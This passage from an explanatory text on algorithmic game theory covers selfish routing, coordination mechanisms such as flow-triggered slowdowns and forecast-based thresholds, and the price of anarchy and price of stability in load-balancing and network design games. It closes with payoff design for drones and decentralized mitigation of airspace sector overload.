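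If the two separate paths exist, the planner can close every street that is not on them. One unit of traffic then splits evenly between the paths, and each trip takes 1½ hours. If the paths must meet somewhere and the planner keeps both open, drivers can go from s₁ to t₂ by changing paths at the shared junction. All traffic then uses both congestible roads, as in Braess's network, and each trip takes 2 hours. If the planner keeps only one path open, each trip also takes 2 hours, because all traffic uses that path's congestible road.

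An algorithm with a guarantee below 4/3 would find closures that give trips of less than 2 hours whenever the separate paths exist, and so solve the path problem. When the paths don't exist, no closures help, so it is hard even to tell whether a network has a useful set of closures. Roughgarden's *Selfish Routing* shows that for general cost functions, keeping every road open can make trips n/2 times as long as necessary in a network with n junctions.

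Choosing which roads to close is hard because there are so many combinations. A planner can test each single closure with one equilibrium calculation, but a network with 246 roads has about 10⁷⁴ possible sets of closures. The best set also depends on demand. In Braess's network with a demand of ½, trips take 1 hour with the free link and 1¼ hours without it. Closing the link helps only when demand is above ⅔.

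### Slowing roads down on purpose

A coordination mechanism raises the costs of some facilities at chosen loads. The planner must usually set these increases before knowing the demand. A city can return toll revenue to drivers but not lost time, so any added delay drivers experience counts towards the social cost. The mechanism can still help because the threat of a delay may change drivers' routes without delaying anyone.

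On Pigou's roads, a planner can achieve the optimum at every level of demand by capping traffic on the congestible road at half a unit. The cap acts as if the road's travel time jumped to infinity above that load. When demand exceeds half a unit, the remaining drivers take the fixed-time road, as they would in the optimum, so nobody experiences the infinite travel time.

Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga (2014) prove in *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* that adding delay to parallel roads can shorten trips only if the added delay jumps at some level of traffic. If the modified costs are continuous, all used roads take equally long in equilibrium. At least one of them carries as much traffic as before or more, so it is no faster than before, and neither are the others. With a jump, drivers may stay on a slower road because any more traffic on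 the faster one would trigger the delay.

A permanent limit can make things worse in heavy traffic. Suppose road 1 takes x hours at load x and road 2 takes 1 + x/4. Without intervention, the price of anarchy peaks at 1.25, at a demand of 1, just as drivers start to use road 2. If the planner limits road 1 to a load of ½, this peak disappears. But as demand grows, almost all traffic must use road 2, and the price of anarchy approaches 1.25 again.

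A temporary slowdown works better. Suppose road 1 takes 1¾ hours when its load is above 0.8 and at most 1.75, and x hours otherwise. Drivers now start to use road 2 at a demand of 0.8 instead of 1, and when traffic is heavy they can use both roads without the slowdown. At intermediate demand, some drivers are delayed. As demand passes 3.8, road 2 becomes as slow as the slowed road 1, so more drivers enter road 1, and its travel time jumps from 48 minutes to 105. Even so, total travel time is never more than about 1.16 times the original optimum.

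Christodoulou, Mehlhorn and Pyrga slow a road once its flow passes a chosen level. For any two parallel roads with affine costs, this reduces the worst ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost from 4/3 to 1.192, and they prove that no mechanism with non-decreasing costs can get below 1.191. They suggest that a speed limit applied only above a certain flow could produce the slowdown. Their simpler mechanism, which uses only permanent limits on flow, guarantees 5/4 for two roads and a ratio below 4/3 for any number of parallel roads. They left general networks open.

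### Slowdowns based on a forecast

Traffic is often predictable from past data. *Learning-Augmented Coordination Mechanisms* uses a demand forecast to design slowdowns for any congestion game with polynomial costs, atomic or nonatomic. The planner also chooses a number β that expresses confidence in the forecast. For nonatomic games with affine costs ax + b, β is between 1 and 2, and the mechanism has three steps:

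1. Replace every cost by βax + b.
2. Compute the equilibrium for these higher costs at the forecast demand, and record each facility's load as its threshold.
3. Charge the original cost ax + b up to the threshold and βax + b above it.

If the forecast is right, the recorded loads form an equilibrium. Nobody triggers a slowdown, and no driver gains by switching routes, because the higher costs would apply on the new route. With β = 2, the higher cost 2ax + b equals the travel time plus the marginal-cost toll, so the recorded loads are optimal even though drivers pay no toll.

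A wrong forecast can trigger slowdowns that serve no purpose. On Pigou's roads with β = 2, a forecast of 0.2 sets the congestible road's threshold at 0.2. If demand turns out to be 0.5, everyone still takes that road, but each trip lasts an hour instead of half an hour.

The table shows the guarantees for affine costs, as multiples of the optimum before any slowdown. When the forecast is right, the guarantees apply to the planned equilibrium. When the forecast is wrong, those in the "lowest-potential" column apply to equilibria that minimize the potential of the modified game.

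| β | Nonatomic, right forecast | Nonatomic, wrong forecast, any equilibrium | Atomic, right forecast | Atomic, wrong forecast, lowest-potential equilibrium | Atomic, wrong forecast, any equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.58 | 2 | 2.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.07 | 2.25 | 1.22 | 3 | 4.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 |

Trusting the forecast is riskier when costs rise more steeply. For polynomial costs of degree d, β can be as high as d + 1, and at that value the planned equilibrium is optimal if the forecast is right. If the forecast is wrong, the efficiency loss ratio is at most (d + 1)² for the lowest-potential equilibria and, in nonatomic games, at most (d + 1)^(d+1) for all equilibria. At d = 4, these limits are 25 and 3,125.

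A planner might want every equilibrium to be optimal when the forecast is right, not just the planned one. The paper proves that in general congestion games, no mechanism that achieves this can bound the efficiency loss when the forecast is wrong. Suppose Ann and Ben are forecast to turn up. Ann chooses between servers 1 and 2, whose costs equal their loads. Ben can use server 2 alone, or server 1 together with a cable that costs almost nothing. The optimum puts Ann on server 1 and Ben on server 2, but the reverse is also an equilibrium and costs slightly more. To rule it out without raising the cost of the optimum, the planner must make the cable cost more than 1. If only Cal turns up instead, and needs only the cable, Cal's cost is more than 1 when it should have been almost zero.

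A mechanism that has at least one optimal equilibrium when the forecast is perfect can be very sensitive to forecast errors. The proof for nonatomic games uses four facilities and two groups of users, each group with a forecast demand of ½. Facilities 1 and 4 always take an hour, while facilities 2 and 3 take x hours at load x. Users in group 1 must use facility 2 and either 1 or 3. Users in group 2 must use facility 3 and either 4 or 2.

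In the optimum, group 1 uses facilities 1 and 2 and group 2 uses facilities 3 and 4, so each user takes 1½ hours. Without intervention, everyone uses facilities 2 and 3 and takes 2 hours. For the optimum to be an equilibrium, facilities 2 and 3 must each take at least an hour at any load above ½. Otherwise, members of group 2 would switch from facility 4 to facility 2, and members of group 1 would switch from facility 1 to facility 3.

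If each group is slightly larger than forecast, both loads exceed ½ whatever anyone chooses, because all of group 1 uses facility 2 and all of group 2 uses facility 3. Each facility then takes at least an hour and every user takes at least 2 hours, while the optimum is still close to 1½ hours. The ratio jumps from 1 to at least about 4/3, which is the price of anarchy without any mechanism.

The theorem applies only to mechanisms that are exactly optimal under a perfect forecast. In this example, accepting a small loss when the forecast is right avoids the collapse. Suppose the travel time on facilities 2 and 3 instead jumps to slightly more than an hour at loads above 0.55. The loss is then about 0.3% if the forecast is right. If both groups are 10% larger than forecast, the outcome is optimal, though a larger error still triggers the jump.

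The same paper proves a weaker collapse, to at least 7/6, for road networks with several origins and destinations and for games in which everyone has the same strategies. In a road network with one origin and one destination, a mechanism can be optimal under a perfect forecast and still tolerate forecast errors up to a chosen size. It raises the thresholds along the slowest route used in the optimum, so unexpected drivers can take that route without triggering a slowdown.

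## What does the theory say about servers, shared links and other resources?

A road gets slower as more people use it, and planners usually judge traffic by total travel time. Other resources can respond differently to use or be judged by a different measure. A server operator may care only about when the last job finishes, and a cable with a fixed price gets cheaper for each user as more people share it. In engineered systems, the designer can also set each component's objective.

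### When the last job to finish is what matters

In Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's model, each player chooses one of m identical links and sends one job over it. All jobs on a link finish together, once the link has carried all of them, so a player's delay is the total size of the jobs on the chosen link. The social cost is the expected time at which the last link finishes.

Suppose two players each send a 1-minute job over one of two identical links. If each chooses a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by changing their probabilities, and they share a link half the time. The last job then finishes after 1.5 minutes on average, compared with 1 minute if they use different links. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proved that this ratio of 3/2 is the highest possible at equilibrium for two identical links.

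With m such jobs and m links, choosing at random is still an equilibrium, but the ratio is higher. The probability that a given link gets k or more jobs is at most 1/k! and not much less. Some link is therefore likely to get k jobs as long as k! is well below m, so the largest load grows very slowly, like log m / log log m. The last job finishes after about 5.5 minutes with a thousand links and 8.8 minutes with a million, while the optimum is always 1 minute. Czumaj and Vöcking later proved that the ratio on identical links grows no faster than log m / log log m.

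Pure equilibria on m identical links are much better. Let L be the time the busiest link takes. If that link carries only one job, no assignment can finish sooner. Otherwise its smallest job takes at most L/2, and since the player with that job does not gain by moving, every other link is busy for at least L/2. The total work is then at least L + (m − 1)L/2, so every assignment takes at least (m + 1)L/(2m). The ratio of L to the optimal time is therefore at most 2m/(m + 1), which is always below 2.

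### When total delay is what matters

With random choices, each job shares its link with (m − 1)/m others on average, so its expected delay is 2 − 1/m minutes. The expected total delay is therefore less than twice the optimum for any number of links, although the ratio for the slowest link grows without limit as m increases.

Suri, Tóth and Zhou studied total delay in *Selfish Load Balancing and Atomic Congestion Games* (2004). In their model, all jobs have the same size, servers may differ in speed, and each player can use only certain servers. They proved that the total delay in a pure equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the optimum, or 2.15 times if all servers are equally fast. For equally fast servers, they also found games with a ratio of 2.01, and Caragiannis and colleagues later showed that the exact worst-case ratio is about 2.012. If there are many jobs per server and the speeds are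 not too different, every equilibrium is close to optimal. This fits the fluid model, where selfish routing is optimal when every delay is proportional to load.

The choice of measure matters for pure equilibria too, when players can use only certain servers. Suppose one server has three 1-minute jobs, three servers have two each, six have one each, and six are empty. Each job has one alternative, a server with one job fewer than its own. No two jobs have the same alternative. A player who moves alone finds the new server as busy as the old one was, so this is an equilibrium. If everyone moved, each job would have a server to itself.

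| Servers | Jobs | Last job finishes: equilibrium | Last job finishes: optimum | Total delay: equilibrium | Total delay: optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | 3 | 1 | 27 | 15 |
| 326 | 325 | 5 | 1 | 645 | 325 |

The second row extends the pattern to a server with five jobs. In larger versions, the ratio for the last job grows without limit, while the ratio for total delay approaches 2. Very crowded servers are rare in these games, so they add little to total delay, but a single one determines when the last job finishes. That finishing time is the right measure for a program that has to wait for all of its parts. Total delay makes more sense for a website that answers unrelated requests, and by that measure selfish choice looks much less harmful.

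### Users who split the bill

In the network design game of Anshelevich and colleagues, n users each need a path between two points of a network. Each link has a fixed price, which its users split equally, so the cost to each user falls as more users share the link. Rosenthal's theorem still guarantees a pure equilibrium. The social cost is the total price of all links in use.

The worst equilibrium can cost n times as much as the optimum, where n is the number of users. Suppose all n users travel between the same two points and can choose between a link with price 1 and a link with price n. If everyone uses the expensive link, each pays 1. A user who moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1, so nobody moves, and the total is n instead of 1. The ratio can't exceed n in any network, because no user at equilibrium pays more than the full price of their path in the optimum, which is at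 most the price of the whole optimal network.

The best equilibrium can also cost more than the optimum. Suppose n users start from the same point and want to reach different destinations. User i can buy a private link for 1/i or join a shared link that costs slightly more than 1. The shared link leads to a hub with free links to all the destinations. In the optimum, everyone uses the shared link.

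Four users who split a shared link that costs 1.01 would each pay 0.2525. User 4 can get a private link for 0.25, so user 4 leaves. The other three now pay 0.337 each, and user 3 leaves for a private link at 0.333. Users 1 and 2 then pay 0.505 each, so user 2 leaves for one at 0.5. User 1 would now have to pay the whole 1.01, and switches to a private link for 1. The total cost has risen from 1.01 to 2.08.

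No other equilibrium exists. If k users share the link, at least one of them has a number of k or higher. That user pays slightly more than 1/k and could pay 1/k or less alone. So all users end up alone and pay

H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

in total, which is called the nth harmonic number. As the price of the shared link approaches 1, the price of stability approaches H(n). This grows only logarithmically, to 5.2 for a hundred users and 14.4 for a million.

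### Why the best equilibrium is never worse than this

A link with price c and x users adds c + c/2 + … + c/x = c·H(x) to Rosenthal's potential. This is between c and c·H(n), so the potential of any outcome is between its social cost and H(n) times its social cost. By contrast, the potential is below the social cost when costs rise with load.

As with rising costs, selfish improvements that start from the optimum lower the potential and end at an equilibrium s, so

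C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(optimum) ≤ H(n)·C(optimum).

The price of stability is therefore at most H(n). But Anshelevich and colleagues show that users may need exponentially many moves to reach an equilibrium, and that it is NP-hard to determine whether there is an equilibrium below a given cost.

The proof doesn't depend on network structure, so the bound also holds when users choose arbitrary sets of facilities. It also holds if a link's total cost rises with the number of users but each extra user adds no more than the one before, or if each link can hold only a limited number of users. The bound fails if users have weights and pay in proportion to them. In that case the potential argument no longer works, and the price of stability can grow in proportion to n.

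Capacity limits cause further problems when a player has several units to place. *Computing Equilibria in Integer Programming Games with Shared Constraints* (Hao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which players can divide whole units among links or containers and pay in proportion to their use. Such games may have no pure equilibrium. The paper's algorithm finds the lowest-cost outcome and computes each player's best reply to it. If a player could gain by switching, the algorithm adds an inequality that excludes the outcome and searches again. The inequality applies only when the other players leave enough room for the switch. In tests on 3,300 games, including some where players choose items from a common pool, the algorithm found the best equilibrium in all but 43 and proved that 16 had none.

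### Links that work in both directions

The example with private links requires one-way links. If users could travel the free links backwards, they could all take user n's private link for a total of 1/n, return to the hub, and continue to their own destinations. This would be optimal, and no user would gain by switching. The exact worst case is H(n) for one-way networks and unknown for two-way networks.

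| Two-way network | Price of stability in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Two users | exactly 4/3 |
| Three users | between 1.542 and 1.634 |
| Ring | at most 3/2 |
| One common source, with a user at every other point | at most a constant |
| One common destination | at most of order log n / log log n |
| Any network | between about 2.25 and about H(n/2) |

Christodoulou, Chung and colleagues (2009) proved the result for two users and the lower bound for three in *On the price of stability for undirected network design*. Li (2008) proved the bound for a common destination in *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. Bilò, Flammini and Moscardelli (2020) proved the constant bound in *The price of stability for undirected broadcast network design*.

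Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014) derive the general upper bound in *An H(n/2) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*. They compare the equilibrium of lowest potential with the optimum and with n other outcomes, one for each user. In the outcome for user i, everyone travels along optimal links to i's starting point, follows i's equilibrium path, and then takes optimal links to their own destination. This involves travelling some links backwards.

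Suppose first that the optimum has a link that everyone uses. If l users share a link in the optimum, at most l or n − l of them use it on these detours, depending on i. On average over the n outcomes, the link adds at most H(n/2) times its price to the potential, instead of up to H(n) times. A longer argument covers other networks. For large n, this improves on H(n) by only about 0.69. The upper bound still grows with n, while the worst known example reaches only 2.25. The general bounds do not seem to have improved since 2014.

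### Writing the players' objectives

A designer can program the goals of drones, sensors or servers, unlike those of drivers and network users. In the model Chandan and colleagues use, a resource is worth W(k) to the system when k agents choose it. The designer chooses the payoff F(k) that each of those agents receives, and each agent tries to maximize the sum of its payoffs. Nobody has to pay these amounts, so they need not add up to the system's welfare. Since each payoff depends only on the number of agents at a resource, the result is a congestion game, and selfish updates always end in a pure equilibrium. The price of anarchy here is the highest possible welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium.

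One natural choice is the marginal contribution, F(k) = W(k) − W(k − 1), the value an agent adds by being there. Like the marginal-cost toll, it always makes the optimum an equilibrium. Another choice is an equal share, F(k) = W(k)/k.

Suppose drones photograph sites, and a second photograph of the same site is worth nothing. Under marginal contribution, a drone alone at a site receives the site's full value, and drones that share a site receive zero. Drone 1 can photograph site A or site B, each worth 1, and drone 2 can photograph A or an empty field. If drone 1 is at A and drone 2 is at the field, neither gains by moving. They cover one site when they could cover both, so the optimal value is twice the equilibrium value. With equal shares, drone 2 would move to A for a payoff of ½, drone 1 would then move to B for a payoff of 1, and the drones would cover both sites, which is the optimum.

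Equal shares have a different weakness, which is that they can draw a drone to a site that is already covered. Suppose drone 1 can only photograph A, and drone 2 chooses between A and a site worth 0.49. Drone 2 prefers half of A, which is worth 0.5, so both drones photograph A in the only equilibrium, and welfare is 1 instead of the possible 1.49. Under marginal contribution, drone 2 would receive nothing at A and go to the other site.

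### Finding the best payoffs with a linear program

To find the payoffs with the best guarantee, Chandan and colleagues describe each resource by three numbers. In the equilibrium x agents use it, in the optimum y agents do, and z agents use it in both. The designer looks for the function F and the smallest number ρ such that, for all possible x, y and z,

W(y) ≤ ρ·W(x) − (x − z)·F(x) + (y − z)·F(x + 1).

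When we add this up over all resources, the last two terms give the sum of what each agent would gain by switching alone to its choice in the optimum. At equilibrium this sum is zero or negative, so the optimal welfare is at most ρ times the equilibrium welfare.

For two drones and a site worth 1, only three cases matter:

- x = 0 and y = 1 require F(1) ≥ 1, and a higher value than 1 does not help.
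- x = 1, y = 1 and z = 0 then require ρ ≥ 2 − F(2).
- x = 2, y = 1 and z = 1 require ρ ≥ 1 + F(2).

For two drones, the best choice is F(2) = ½, which gives ρ = 3/2. This is the equal share, so no other payoff rule that depends only on the number of drones at a site has a better guarantee. For three drones, the best payoffs are 1, 3/7 and 2/7, which are slightly less than equal shares when drones overlap. The same program gives the other values in the table.

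| Drones | Marginal contribution | Equal shares | Best payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1.667 | 1.571 |
| 10 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.582 |
| No limit | 2 | 2 | 1.582 |

Gairing had already found the limit of e/(e − 1), or about 1.582, for covering problems like this one. Feige's 1998 work implies that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better ratio unless P = NP, even if it controls all the drones directly.

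The method is exact because, as in Roughgarden's completeness theorem, the solution also yields a game that attains the ratio. This exactness depends on keeping track of z. For two players with affine costs, an earlier program that omits z gives a bound of 2.5, although the true value is 2. The number of inequalities grows only with the square of the number of agents. If there are several types of resource, the designer can solve a separate program for each type, and the overall guarantee is the worst of the results. The guarantee also covers agents that use no-regret learning.

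*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (2026) extends the methods for computing the ratio and finding the best payoffs to agents that exchange information over a network. It also gives formulas for the best payoffs on various networks when each extra agent at a resource adds less value than the one before, or more. Determining when these games have a pure equilibrium is still an open problem.

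### Relieving overloaded airspace

Air traffic controllers can safely handle only a limited number of aircraft in a sector at once. In *Game-theoretic Regulated Decentralized Coordination for Airspace Sector Overload Mitigation*, Im, Delahaye and colleagues (2025) treat each sector as a player that can delay the departures of its assigned flights by up to 30 minutes, in steps of 5. A sector's overload is the number of aircraft above its capacity, added up over time. Each sector minimizes its own overload plus κ times the overload of all other sectors, where κ is between 0 (selfish) and 1 (fully cooperative).

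If κ = 1, all players have the same objective, and total overload is a potential. For smaller κ, there is generally no potential, because one sector's move can overload another. Im and colleagues therefore forbid any move that would overload a sector at a time when it was not already overloaded. The list of overloaded sectors and times can then only stay the same or shrink. It can shrink only finitely often, and while it stays the same, the game has a potential, so the players cannot keep improving forever. The process must end at an outcome where no sector can do better by a permitted move, though some overload may remain.

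They tested this on a month of recorded flights through the 28 sectors of the Brest region in France. They compared it with a central optimizer that controls every flight, and with a first-come-first-served rule that delays each flight in turn until it causes no overload or reaches the maximum delay.

| Method | Overload removed, capacity 10 | Overload removed, capacity 7 | Average delay, capacity 10 | Computing time, capacity 10 |
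|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish sectors (κ = 0) | 71% | 51% | – | about 2.3 s |
| Cooperative sectors (κ > 0) | 99% | 80–81% | 14 min | 1.3–1.5 s |
| First come, first served | 98% | 78% | 3.7 min | 0.04 s |
| Central optimizer | 100% | 88% | 18 min | 7.9 s |

The jump from 71% to 99% needs almost no cooperation. It already occurs at κ = 0.000001, which is too small to make any sector accept more overload of its own to help the others. At that level, κ mostly breaks ties between schedules that are equally good for a sector but not for its neighbours, and selfish sectors evidently have many such schedules.

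The advantage over first come, first served is much smaller, at one to three percentage points, and that rule is faster and delays flights less. A further optimization step cuts the cooperative sectors' average delay to 2.5 minutes without adding overload, but the resulting schedule may not be an equilibrium and spreads delays less evenly among sectors. At the tighter capacity, cooperative sectors achieve 91% of the central optimizer's reduction in overload but leave about 1.7 times as much, while the central optimizer takes more than 60 times as long.

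These results come from simulations that assume every sector has the same capacity. The scheme is only partly decentralized, since the sectors must share their flight plans, take turns in a fixed order, and check every move against the whole region's traffic.
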